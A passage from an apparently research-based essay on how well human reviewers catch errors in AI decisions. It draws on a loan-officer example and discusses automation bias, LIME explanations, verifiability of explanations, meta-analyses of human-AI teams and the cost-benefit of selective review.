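
The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. These figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The groups were also small, and Sánchez treats evidence from simulated readings as a reason for further research, not as a demonstrated effect.

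The fall was smaller in the 2025 trial, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that doctors have become better at resisting wrong advice. Experience does not always help either. In research on pilots, those with more experience were more prone to errors of omission.

### Why errors get past reviewers

Reviewers of a better model have fewer errors to find, and this can make each one harder to catch. Suppose the bank's model issues 1,000 refusals and 20 of them are wrong. An officer doubts 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the right ones. She therefore doubts 16 wrong refusals and 98 right ones, so about six in seven of her doubts are unfounded. If 200 of the refusals were wrong, she would doubt 160 wrong ones and 80 right ones, and two thirds of her doubts would be justified. Her judgment is equally good in both cases, but with the better model she soon learns that following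 up a doubt usually wastes her time.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which a system's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. An officer who reviews a model's decisions for six months without seeing a mistake has no such reason to be sceptical.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an output as it becomes harder to verify independently. The loan officer can check whether a default belongs to the plumber by comparing a name and a date of birth, but she might have to telephone his customers to find out whether his income will last. This is a problem for case-by-case checking because banks buy models mainly to answer the second kind of question. Making verification easy is not enough by itself, though, since the Greek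 teachers missed errors that they only had to count to five to find.

A heavy workload makes this worse because reviewers can give less attention to each output. For example, the breast radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed had very little time to consider what their tool marked.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters, because those who see the output first may treat it as a starting point and adjust it too little. Goulas and colleagues write that the teachers in their study anchored strongly on the suggested mark. An officer who already knows that the model refused the plumber may likewise read the file for reasons to refuse.

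Over time, reviewers may also lose the ability to find errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, describe their own experiment, in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its mistakes after it was taken away. A loan officer who has learned from the model that irregular income means default can no longer be expected to notice when the model makes that mistake.

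### Why practice may differ from the laboratory

In some ways the experiments probably understate how well reviewers perform in practice. Students in a simulator have little to lose if they miss an error. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or wait a day, none of which is possible with a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized research on language models in diagnosis has used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in progress. Researchers may also insert errors that are more persuasive than those a model would make.

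Other features of the experiments make reviewers look better than they are. Qazi's group gave one set of physicians recommendations that were wrong half the time, so an attentive physician could soon have become suspicious. A reviewer at work may see one error in a hundred outputs, at the end of a long shift. Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the fair mark easy to work out. They say the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of real marking might make teachers rely more on the AI, though these conditions might also make them rely more on their own judgment.

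Short experiments also miss how reviewers change. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice took account of this. They define an *immediate effect*, δ, which is how much the advice changes results for someone receiving it for the first time. The *habituation effect*, Δ, is the difference between the results of someone who has had the advice all along and those of someone who has only just received it. The overall effect of the advice, τ, is the sum of the two:

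τ = δ + Δ

Suppose that loan officers with no model decide 80 percent of files correctly, officers who get the model today decide 88 percent correctly, and those who have used it for a year decide 83 percent correctly. Then the immediate effect δ is 8 points, the effect of habituation Δ is −5 points, and the total effect τ is 3 points. A one-day experiment would have measured only the 8-point gain. Habituation can also improve results, if officers gradually learn where the model fails.

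To tell these effects apart, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people different dates to start and stop using the advice, with some always using it and some never using it. A bank with enough officers could do this. It would also learn whether the officers' own skill had declined, by seeing how well they decide after losing the model.

Figures from practice are harder to get, because somebody has to establish afterwards that the output was wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites one example in which machines that read heart recordings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 percent. The clinicians accepted wrong outputs far less often than Skitka's students, who followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions.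 But this is a single type of error, and clinicians can read a heart recording themselves, whereas a loan officer has no comparable way to see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Instructions, warnings and accountability

Telling people to check is the easiest remedy, and Skitka tested it in a second experiment with 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The researchers told some students that they could verify the computer's instructions, and others that they must. They told a third group to verify everything too, and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

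| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| That they could verify | 3.84 |
| That they must verify | 3.31 |
| About automation bias, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about automation bias made a reliable difference; the order to verify, the word on the screen and the second crew member did not. However, the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and could not give the gauges their full attention. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and nothing reduced that number. This makes sense if attention is the difficulty, because an unannounced event, unlike a wrong instruction, doesn't prompt a person to check anything.

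Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the lesson reduced one kind of error by about a third, but the students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. Such a lesson takes few resources, but Skitka counted errors only on the 12 events where the computer failed, so we can't tell whether the lesson also made the students reject more correct instructions.

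Even a brief warning can make reviewers less likely to follow a system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute asked university students to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue, which people can do well unaided. An AI system offered a diagnosis for each image and made systematic mistakes. The researchers told one group that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time, told another that it was right 80 percent of the time, and gave a third group no figure. Stating the error rate reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than stating the accuracy rate did, although both statements contain the same information.

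In another of their experiments, a general warning that AI systems can be mistaken or biased helped people avoid some errors. But those who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who did the task alone, so for a task this easy, removing the system would have worked better than warning people.

Warnings may also make people less willing to accept good advice. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which people who saw any accuracy figure, whether a success rate or an error rate, were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than people who saw none. This is useful if the recommendations are bad, but if they are mostly good, a bank's warning could lead officers to overturn correct decisions along with wrong ones.

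Another common proposal is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. In a simulator experiment, researchers tried to make some professional pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case a bank could not produce the same result with a stricter policy.

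Accountability can also encourage deference. If a bank disciplines officers for overrides that turn out badly, but never for approving the model's mistakes, an officer is safest agreeing with the model. To avoid this, the bank would have to examine the decisions where she agreed with the model as well as those where she didn't. It would also have to give her enough time to do the checking it holds her responsible for, or she becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

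### Deciding before seeing the output

Green thought it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the model's recommendation. An officer who has already assessed the plumber can compare her own view with the refusal, and if they differ, she knows where to look. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give this some support, but only when separate experiments are compared.

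People who decide before seeing the AI's output can still give up a correct view, as the pathology experts whom Jovchevski and colleagues describe sometimes did. Deciding first may also make people too attached to their own view. The bone-age radiologists and the Danish physicians decided first and often gave the AI's result little weight. Neither group was compared with people who saw the output first, so the order may not have been responsible. But a bank that has its officers decide first should expect some of them to reject correct outputs because they have already committed to a different answer.

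The main drawback is the extra work. The officer has to assess every applicant as though the bank had no model, then compare her answer with the model's and deal with any disagreements. A bank that adopted the model to save time would save none on these cases and might lose some. It could use the procedure only for refusals, but then the officer would know the model's answer before she opened the file.

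### Planted errors

A bank that tests its officers with planted errors before adopting a model can keep planting them in the officers' normal work, as long as no decision on an altered file takes effect. Officers would then encounter errors more often, and the bank could measure how many they catch.

Measuring how often a bank officer catches errors takes more files than one might expect. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36 and 81 percent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. A bank might need to combine several officers' results to get a useful figure, and the figure would cover only the kinds of error that someone at the bank had thought to plant.

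The evidence that planted errors would keep people alert is indirect. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw a system fail from the beginning followed its advice less. They add that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use the system at all. The bank should therefore also count how many correct refusals its officers overturn before and after it starts planting errors, because it could otherwise mistake general suspicion for better judgment.

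### Cues about accuracy and confidence

The remedies above are meant to make people more careful in general. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues about which outputs to doubt. They gave six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had been trained in AI. They deliberately put a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of the cases.

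One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, which was averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

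The reported gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so we cannot tell from it whether physicians also accepted less of the right advice. This would matter a great deal in practice, where errors are much rarer than one in two. Suppose the cues raised scores by 20 points on flawed cases and lowered them by 5 points on sound ones. With half the cases flawed, the average gain would be 7.5 points, close to what Qazi and colleagues found. With one case in 20 flawed, the same cues would lower the average by 3.75 points. If the cues did no harm on sound cases, they would still help when errors were rare, but the average gain would be much smaller.

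Someone also has to run three more models on every case. It is unclear whether the physicians became better reviewers or followed a second automated signal that was better than the first. Other cues of this kind, such as the step-by-step scores that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, have done less well. Qazi and colleagues took their ratings from several models, which may have made those ratings better at identifying the flawed recommendations.

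A signal like this cannot be more reliable than the information behind it. If the bank gave three other models the same credit record that caused the first model's error, they might all attribute the other man's default to the plumber, and the officer would see a green light beside the refusal.

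## Whether explaining a single decision helps the reviewer

A warning light shows the loan officer that a refusal may be wrong, but not what to look for in the plumber's file. A local explanation might show her that by listing the facts that drove the refusal. If nobody can explain the model as a whole, this is the main help a bank can offer her. But the explanation may misdescribe the model, and even a correct one may not help her tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

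### How LIME explains one refusal

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to a model's inner workings. It only has to be able to submit applications to the model and read the results. To explain the plumber's refusal, it does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of his application, switching off some of the facts at random.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the output.
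3. It scores each copy by how close it is to the real application.
4. It fits a small linear model to the outputs, counting errors on close copies more heavily. The linear model adds up one weight for each fact.
5. It shows the officer the weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search for the explanation ξ(x) that makes a sum as small as possible:

ξ(x) = argmin_(g∈G) [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

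L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the plumber's application, and f is the bank's model.
- g is a candidate explanation, and G is the set of all candidates, here linear models.
- z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros showing which facts are still switched on.
- f(z) is the bank model's output for the copy, and g(z′) is what the explanation predicts that output to be.
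- π_x(z) is the copy's closeness to the real application. It equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ controls how quickly closeness falls as the distance grows.
- L is the total error of the explanation, with each copy's squared error multiplied by its closeness.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the explanation uses at most K facts and to infinity if it uses more.

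Checking every possible set of K facts would take too long, so LIME first picks K promising ones with a standard statistical shortcut and then fits their weights. In 2016, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Switching off a fact means deleting a word in a text or greying out a patch of a photograph. A loan application has no natural "off", so someone has to choose a replacement for each fact. Suppose the bank replaces "two missed payments" with "none" and "self-employed" with "salaried", and leaves the rest of the plumber's file unchanged. With two facts, there are four versions of his application. Suppose also that each changed fact halves a version's closeness to the original.

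| Version | Missed payments | Self-employed | Closeness | Model's risk of default | Risk according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real application | Yes | Yes | 1 | 70% | 66% |
| No missed payments | No | Yes | 0.5 | 30% | 38% |
| Salaried | Yes | No | 0.5 | 24% | 32% |
| Both changed | No | No | 0.25 | 20% | 4% |

The linear model that fits best, if it may also include a constant, is

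risk = 4 + 28 × (missed payments) + 34 × (self-employed).

The officer would see that being self-employed added 34 percentage points to the plumber's risk and that the missed payments added 28.

Now a salaried decorator applies who is like the plumber in every other way, including two missed payments. From the plumber's explanation, the officer might expect those payments to add the same 28 points to the decorator's risk. According to the table, they add four, since the model puts his risk at 24 percent with them and 20 percent without. If the next applicant also differs in age, income and debts, the four versions contain no information about her. LIME would have to start again with copies of her application.

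### Whether the explanation describes the model

The explanation in this example is inaccurate even for the plumber. With both facts changed, it gives a risk of 4 percent, while the model gives 20 percent. In the model, missed payments raise the risk far more for a self-employed applicant than for a salaried one, and no sum of separate weights can express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model behaves very irregularly even close to the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

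The weights also depend on which copies LIME happens to draw. If it never drew the version with both facts changed, the best fit to the other three would give self-employment 46 points and the missed payments 40, even though the plumber and the model were the same. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME and argues that users should not overlook it. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method fairly robust to sampling noise. Drawing thousands of copies makes the weights steadier, but they can still describe the model poorly.

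Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on readable models that used at most ten features in any one case, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90 percent of them. This is a good result, but people need LIME to explain opaque models, where nobody can check its answers this way. Rudin would avoid the problem by using a readable model instead.

A language model can explain its decision in ordinary sentences, which resemble an officer's reasons more than a list of weights does. But the explanation is a further output of the model, and it need not describe how the model reached its decision. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this. They had a language model extract facts from news articles about wildlife conservation, then write plausible but wrong answers to the same questions. For a study carried out in Scotland, for example,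 the wrong answer was Alberta, Canada. In a separate request, they gave the model an article and an answer and told it to justify the answer. Sometimes the model explained that a wrong answer was wrong. When it defended one instead, the defence could not have been the reason for the answer, because the model had written that answer in response to a request for a wrong one.

That case is contrived, because the justification came from a separate request. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can at least influence the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 2025) expected this to give doctors a transparent rationale they could trace and check. But the reasoning may still leave out something that affected the answer. Testing for such omissions requires changing a suspected influence,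 seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Yu and colleagues did not do this, and they too list limited explainability among the remaining problems.

An unfaithful explanation may still help an officer if it happens to lead her to the evidence. The plumber has more reason to object to one. If the bank tells him it refused him for missed payments when the model's output depended on his postcode, he will contest the missed payments in his appeal and not the use of his postcode.

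### Recognising a bad model and recognising a bad output

Explanations can help people recognise a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions on new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had classed a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

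The students also saw the photographs a second time, which may explain some of the change. But in another test, people with no training in machine learning used LIME to compare two models that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. Most identified the model that did better on new web pages, although it scored lower on the original test data.

In both tests people judged a model, and they had several explanations to compare. Snow is suspicious because it keeps turning up in the explanations. A loan officer who reads one explanation for one applicant sees no such pattern. She also has to decide whether this refusal is wrong, and even a bad model may refuse someone who should be refused.

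Early experiments on single decisions often seemed to show that explanations helped. In many of them the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores. If an officer judges 70 percent of applicants correctly and the model judges 85 percent correctly, explanations that made her accept every output would raise her accuracy to 85 percent, even though she would catch none of the model's errors.

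Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to the improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

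This result is several years old and concerns AI systems much weaker than today's. But what it shows about people does not obviously depend on how strong the AI is. Better systems also tend to write more convincing explanations.

Making the explanations more faithful may not help either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that studies comparing readable models with opaque models that had explanations added found no significant difference in how well people decided. The apartment experiments in which people saw a model's exact arithmetic fit this pattern.

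### A maze and a forecast

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute these failures to how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. They argue that an explanation will make people check more only if it saves them much of that effort, which it didn't in most earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation was a list of ingredients. Judging the ingredients took about as much guesswork as judging the meal.

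They tested this with a task in which an explanation could save a lot of work. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a path drawn from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

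| Comparison | Effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Drawn path or no path, maze of 10 × 10 squares | No difference |
| Drawn path or no path, 25 × 25 | No reliable difference |
| Drawn path or no path, 50 × 50 | Less often with the path |
| Drawn path or written directions, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Less often with the drawn path |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct answer, 50 × 50 | Less often with the larger bonus |

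The small maze was so easy that the path saved people no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the middle-sized maze as well, but it didn't. The written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn path but were tedious to follow, and people who received them did no better than people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

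The researchers built every wrong path to contain a visible mistake, but errors are rarely so easy to see. The paths also did not come from any real AI's reasoning. Still, the comparison between drawn and written paths is strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the content was the same in both.

Fok and Weld turn this into a general thesis. In their view, an explanation improves a person's decisions about individual cases only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take an enormous amount of time but checking a proposed one is quick. Their arithmetic shows how much verification is worth. Suppose an AI labels images correctly only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone can accept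 those answers and work out the rest herself, which makes her accurate in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of cases.

Without verifiable explanations, such an AI would be useless to her.

An explanation may also let a person check only part of an answer. If the path crosses a wall, she knows the argument for that exit is bad, but she still has to find the right one. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them would do little to answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

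To support the thesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, including one from a lending task, the explanation did not allow verification, and people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people working with the AI did outperform both. In the other three, including the two from Bansal and colleagues, people given explanations also outperformed both, but so did people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published, so the pattern needed testing on new experiments.

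Forecasting reoffending is at the opposite extreme from solving a maze. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, found that it was the most common legal task in experiments of this kind. Participants usually had to predict from a person's profile whether they would be arrested again within two years. Suppose the explanation cites a defendant's age, 22, and his three earlier arrests. A judge can confirm both facts in a minute, but this won't help her know whether he will be arrested again, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as whether he finds work.

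The explanation can also mislead her in two ways that Fok and Weld describe. It reassures her when the model gives a wrong forecast for reasons that sound sensible, and it may lead her to reject a right forecast when the reason looks foolish.

Reviewing the plumber's refusal involves some of both tasks. An explanation that cited the other man's default would save the officer from searching the whole file for the mistake. One that cited the plumber's irregular income would leave her no surer whether he will repay. A bank could therefore expect local explanations to help its officers much more with errors in the record than with errors of prediction. It could help them further by showing the relevant entry beside the explanation. Some officers would still miss the mistake, as did many of the Greek teachers who only had to count right answers.

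### Source material and written reasons

More recent experiments with language models are a harder test of the thesis, because a fluent explanation can seem to verify an answer without doing so. Irons and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers taken from the conservation articles, about 30 percent of which were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only the model's written justification. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported averages.

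| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| Written justification | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the justification behaved very differently from those who didn't. They accepted nearly everything, so they did well on right answers but also accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

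The experiment was somewhat unfair to written explanations. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to argue for the answer. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept it, and they could not open the article. Still, a bank that asked a language model to explain another model's refusals could easily create the same situation by accident.

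The three paragraphs are closer to a drawn path, since they let people compare the answer with the source. As the thesis predicts, people who saw them accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who saw the justification. But they were no more accurate overall than people with the full article. Easier checking saved them about 13 seconds a judgment but made them somewhat too suspicious, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain what they needed. When answers summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than people with the justification. The groups did about equally well on simple facts such as a location.

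People do not always accept more wrong answers when they get an explanation. For *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to assess, along with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some neither. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

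Participants relied on 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no reliable difference to either figure. But explanations did affect how much participants read. Without one, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent with one. Participants said they based their decisions on the evidence 68 percent of the time and on the explanation 52 percent of the time. One wrote that explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic", which they could do because they had the documents to compare.

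So people with explanations read less and decided about equally well. This is more encouraging than the results of Bansal's and Irons's groups, most likely because everyone could reach the evidence so easily. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside websites, they clicked on one only 10 to 28 percent of the time. But every participant here had the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the documents improved their decisions. Choosing "more research" is also easier than identifying an error, and a loan officer with a queue of applicants cannot choose it every time she is unsure.

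A model's written reasoning has helped doctors less. Yu and colleagues asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five real cases each of rare blood diseases. The physicians answered first from the admission record alone, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's step-by-step reasoning and analysis. Their scores rose after they saw the list, mainly because the less experienced physicians improved. The reasoning produced no significant further gain.

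When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, physicians' answers rarely improved. The odds that their answers stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high as when the list included the correct diagnosis. After they read the reasoning, the figure was about 54. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 6 to 5,868 and 7 to 6,921. The data support a large effect, but its size is almost entirely unknown, and they cannot show that the reasoning made matters worse.

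The figures also don't show that the model led many physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis. They combine answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, and a list without the right answer gives a physician nothing to improve with. The experiment does suggest that reading the reasoning did not help physicians notice that something was missing. They rated the model's help as less useful in these cases, but only after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis.

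The model's reasoning gave the physicians an argument about an admission record they had already read. To confirm a rare blood disease, a physician usually needs a biopsy or a specialised test, and an explanation of the model's reasoning cannot replace it.

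## When a human check improves the result

A reviewer who catches most of a model's errors can still make a bank's decisions worse, because she will also overturn some correct outputs. Whether her checks help depends on what share of the errors she catches, what share of the correct outputs she overturns, and how often the model is wrong.

### Errors corrected and errors added

A simple calculation needs five quantities:

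- e is the model's error rate.
- d is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones.
- L is the loss from one error.
- c is the cost of one check.

A check removes an error with probability e·d and adds one with probability (1 − e)·f. It pays if

[e·d − (1 − e)·f] · L > c.

If checks cost nothing, the bank breaks even when

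e = f / (d + f).

Suppose the bank's model decides 10,000 applications, and its officers wrongly overturn 2 percent of the model's correct decisions. The table shows the results for two model error rates and two levels of officer skill at correcting errors. All the bank's figures in this section are illustrative.

| Model's error rate (e) | Share of errors corrected (d) | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
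|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 2% | 60% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| 5% | 30% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |

Officers who correct 60 percent of a model's errors break even when the model is wrong about 3.2 percent of the time. They improve the results of a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time and worsen those of a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time, though they work equally well in both cases. The better model gives them fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to change by mistake. If they correct only 30 percent of errors, the break-even error rate rises to 6.25 percent.

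Even in the first row, the officers make 10,000 checks to remove a net 110 errors. If an error costs $5,000, each check saves $55 on average, so a check that takes an hour of an officer's time may cost more than it saves.

Using a single L for every error is a simplification. At the 2 percent error rate, free checks would still be worthwhile if the errors the officers corrected were, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones they added. The answer also depends on whose losses count. A bank that counts only its own losses will value a wrong refusal at the profit it missed on the loan, and leave out what the plumber loses by not replacing his van.

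A reviewer who catches more errors is not necessarily better, because they may also reject more right answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article caught far more wrong answers than people with only the written justification, but they also rejected more right ones. If each rejection counted as an override, people with the article would break even when the model was wrong about 11 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for people with the justification. People with only the justification would therefore do less damage to an accurate model's results, even though they missed more errors.

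### People, AI and both together

Experiments that measure people alone, an AI alone and the two together show which effect is larger in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people and AI did better together.

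| People and AI together, compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

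The relevant comparison depends on what the bank would do otherwise. If its officers now decide without a model, giving them one will probably help. If it already has a model that predicts better than its officers, the results suggest that letting the officers make the final decision will probably lower accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers added four more errors per 100 reviews than they removed. On photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so their changes removed 17 more errors per 100 than they added. Because the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference came from d and f. Vaccaro and colleagues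 hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, human checks are less likely to help banks and agencies that adopt a model because it outperforms their staff.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But results varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen at any particular bank.

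*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* covered mainly older kinds of AI, but more recent work mostly points the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up from the same group, finds that people with AI still outperform people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The confidence interval for this loss (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the one in the earlier paper, so there is no clear sign that the loss has grown. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises trials of physicians using language models. In two of them, one published in 2026, physicians did better with AI than with ordinary resources, but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

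The average may be too pessimistic. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the original result and finds that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in studies that told participants the right answers afterwards, though the evidence for this difference is tentative. A bank can give its officers this feedback about mistakes in an applicant's record, such as a default that was really someone else's, but it can't normally tell them whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

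### Sending only some cases to a person

A bank can use *selective review*, in which a person checks only some decisions, chosen by the stakes, by the model's confidence or at random.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 percent wrong, and the officers who check its outputs correct 60 percent of the errors but spoil 2 percent of the right outputs. If they check every file, 390 errors remain. If the 2,000 outputs in which the model is least confident contain 80 percent of its errors, checking only those corrects 240 errors and adds 32, which leaves 292 errors across all 10,000 decisions. Checking the other 8,000 would correct 60 more errors but add 158. At $5,000 an error, each check is worth an average of $520 when officers check only the least confident outputs, compared with $55 when they check every file.

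The officers may behave differently with selected files. They have a fifth as many files to check, and one in five contains an error instead of one in twenty, so they may catch more. But if they know the model was unsure, they may also distrust outputs that were right. If they wrongly changed 10 percent of those, they would add 160 errors, and the net gain would fall from 208 to 80, less than the gain from checking every file at the original rates.

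Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, offer a way to decide which cases people should get. Their AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. If it simply chose the likelier answer, it would be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. They measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. With free checks, a person should decide whenever

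V(x) > max{x, 1 − x}.

At that level of confidence, the gap between the two sides equals e·d − (1 − e)·f, so the bank doesn't need to measure d and f separately if it knows how accurate its officers' final decisions are.

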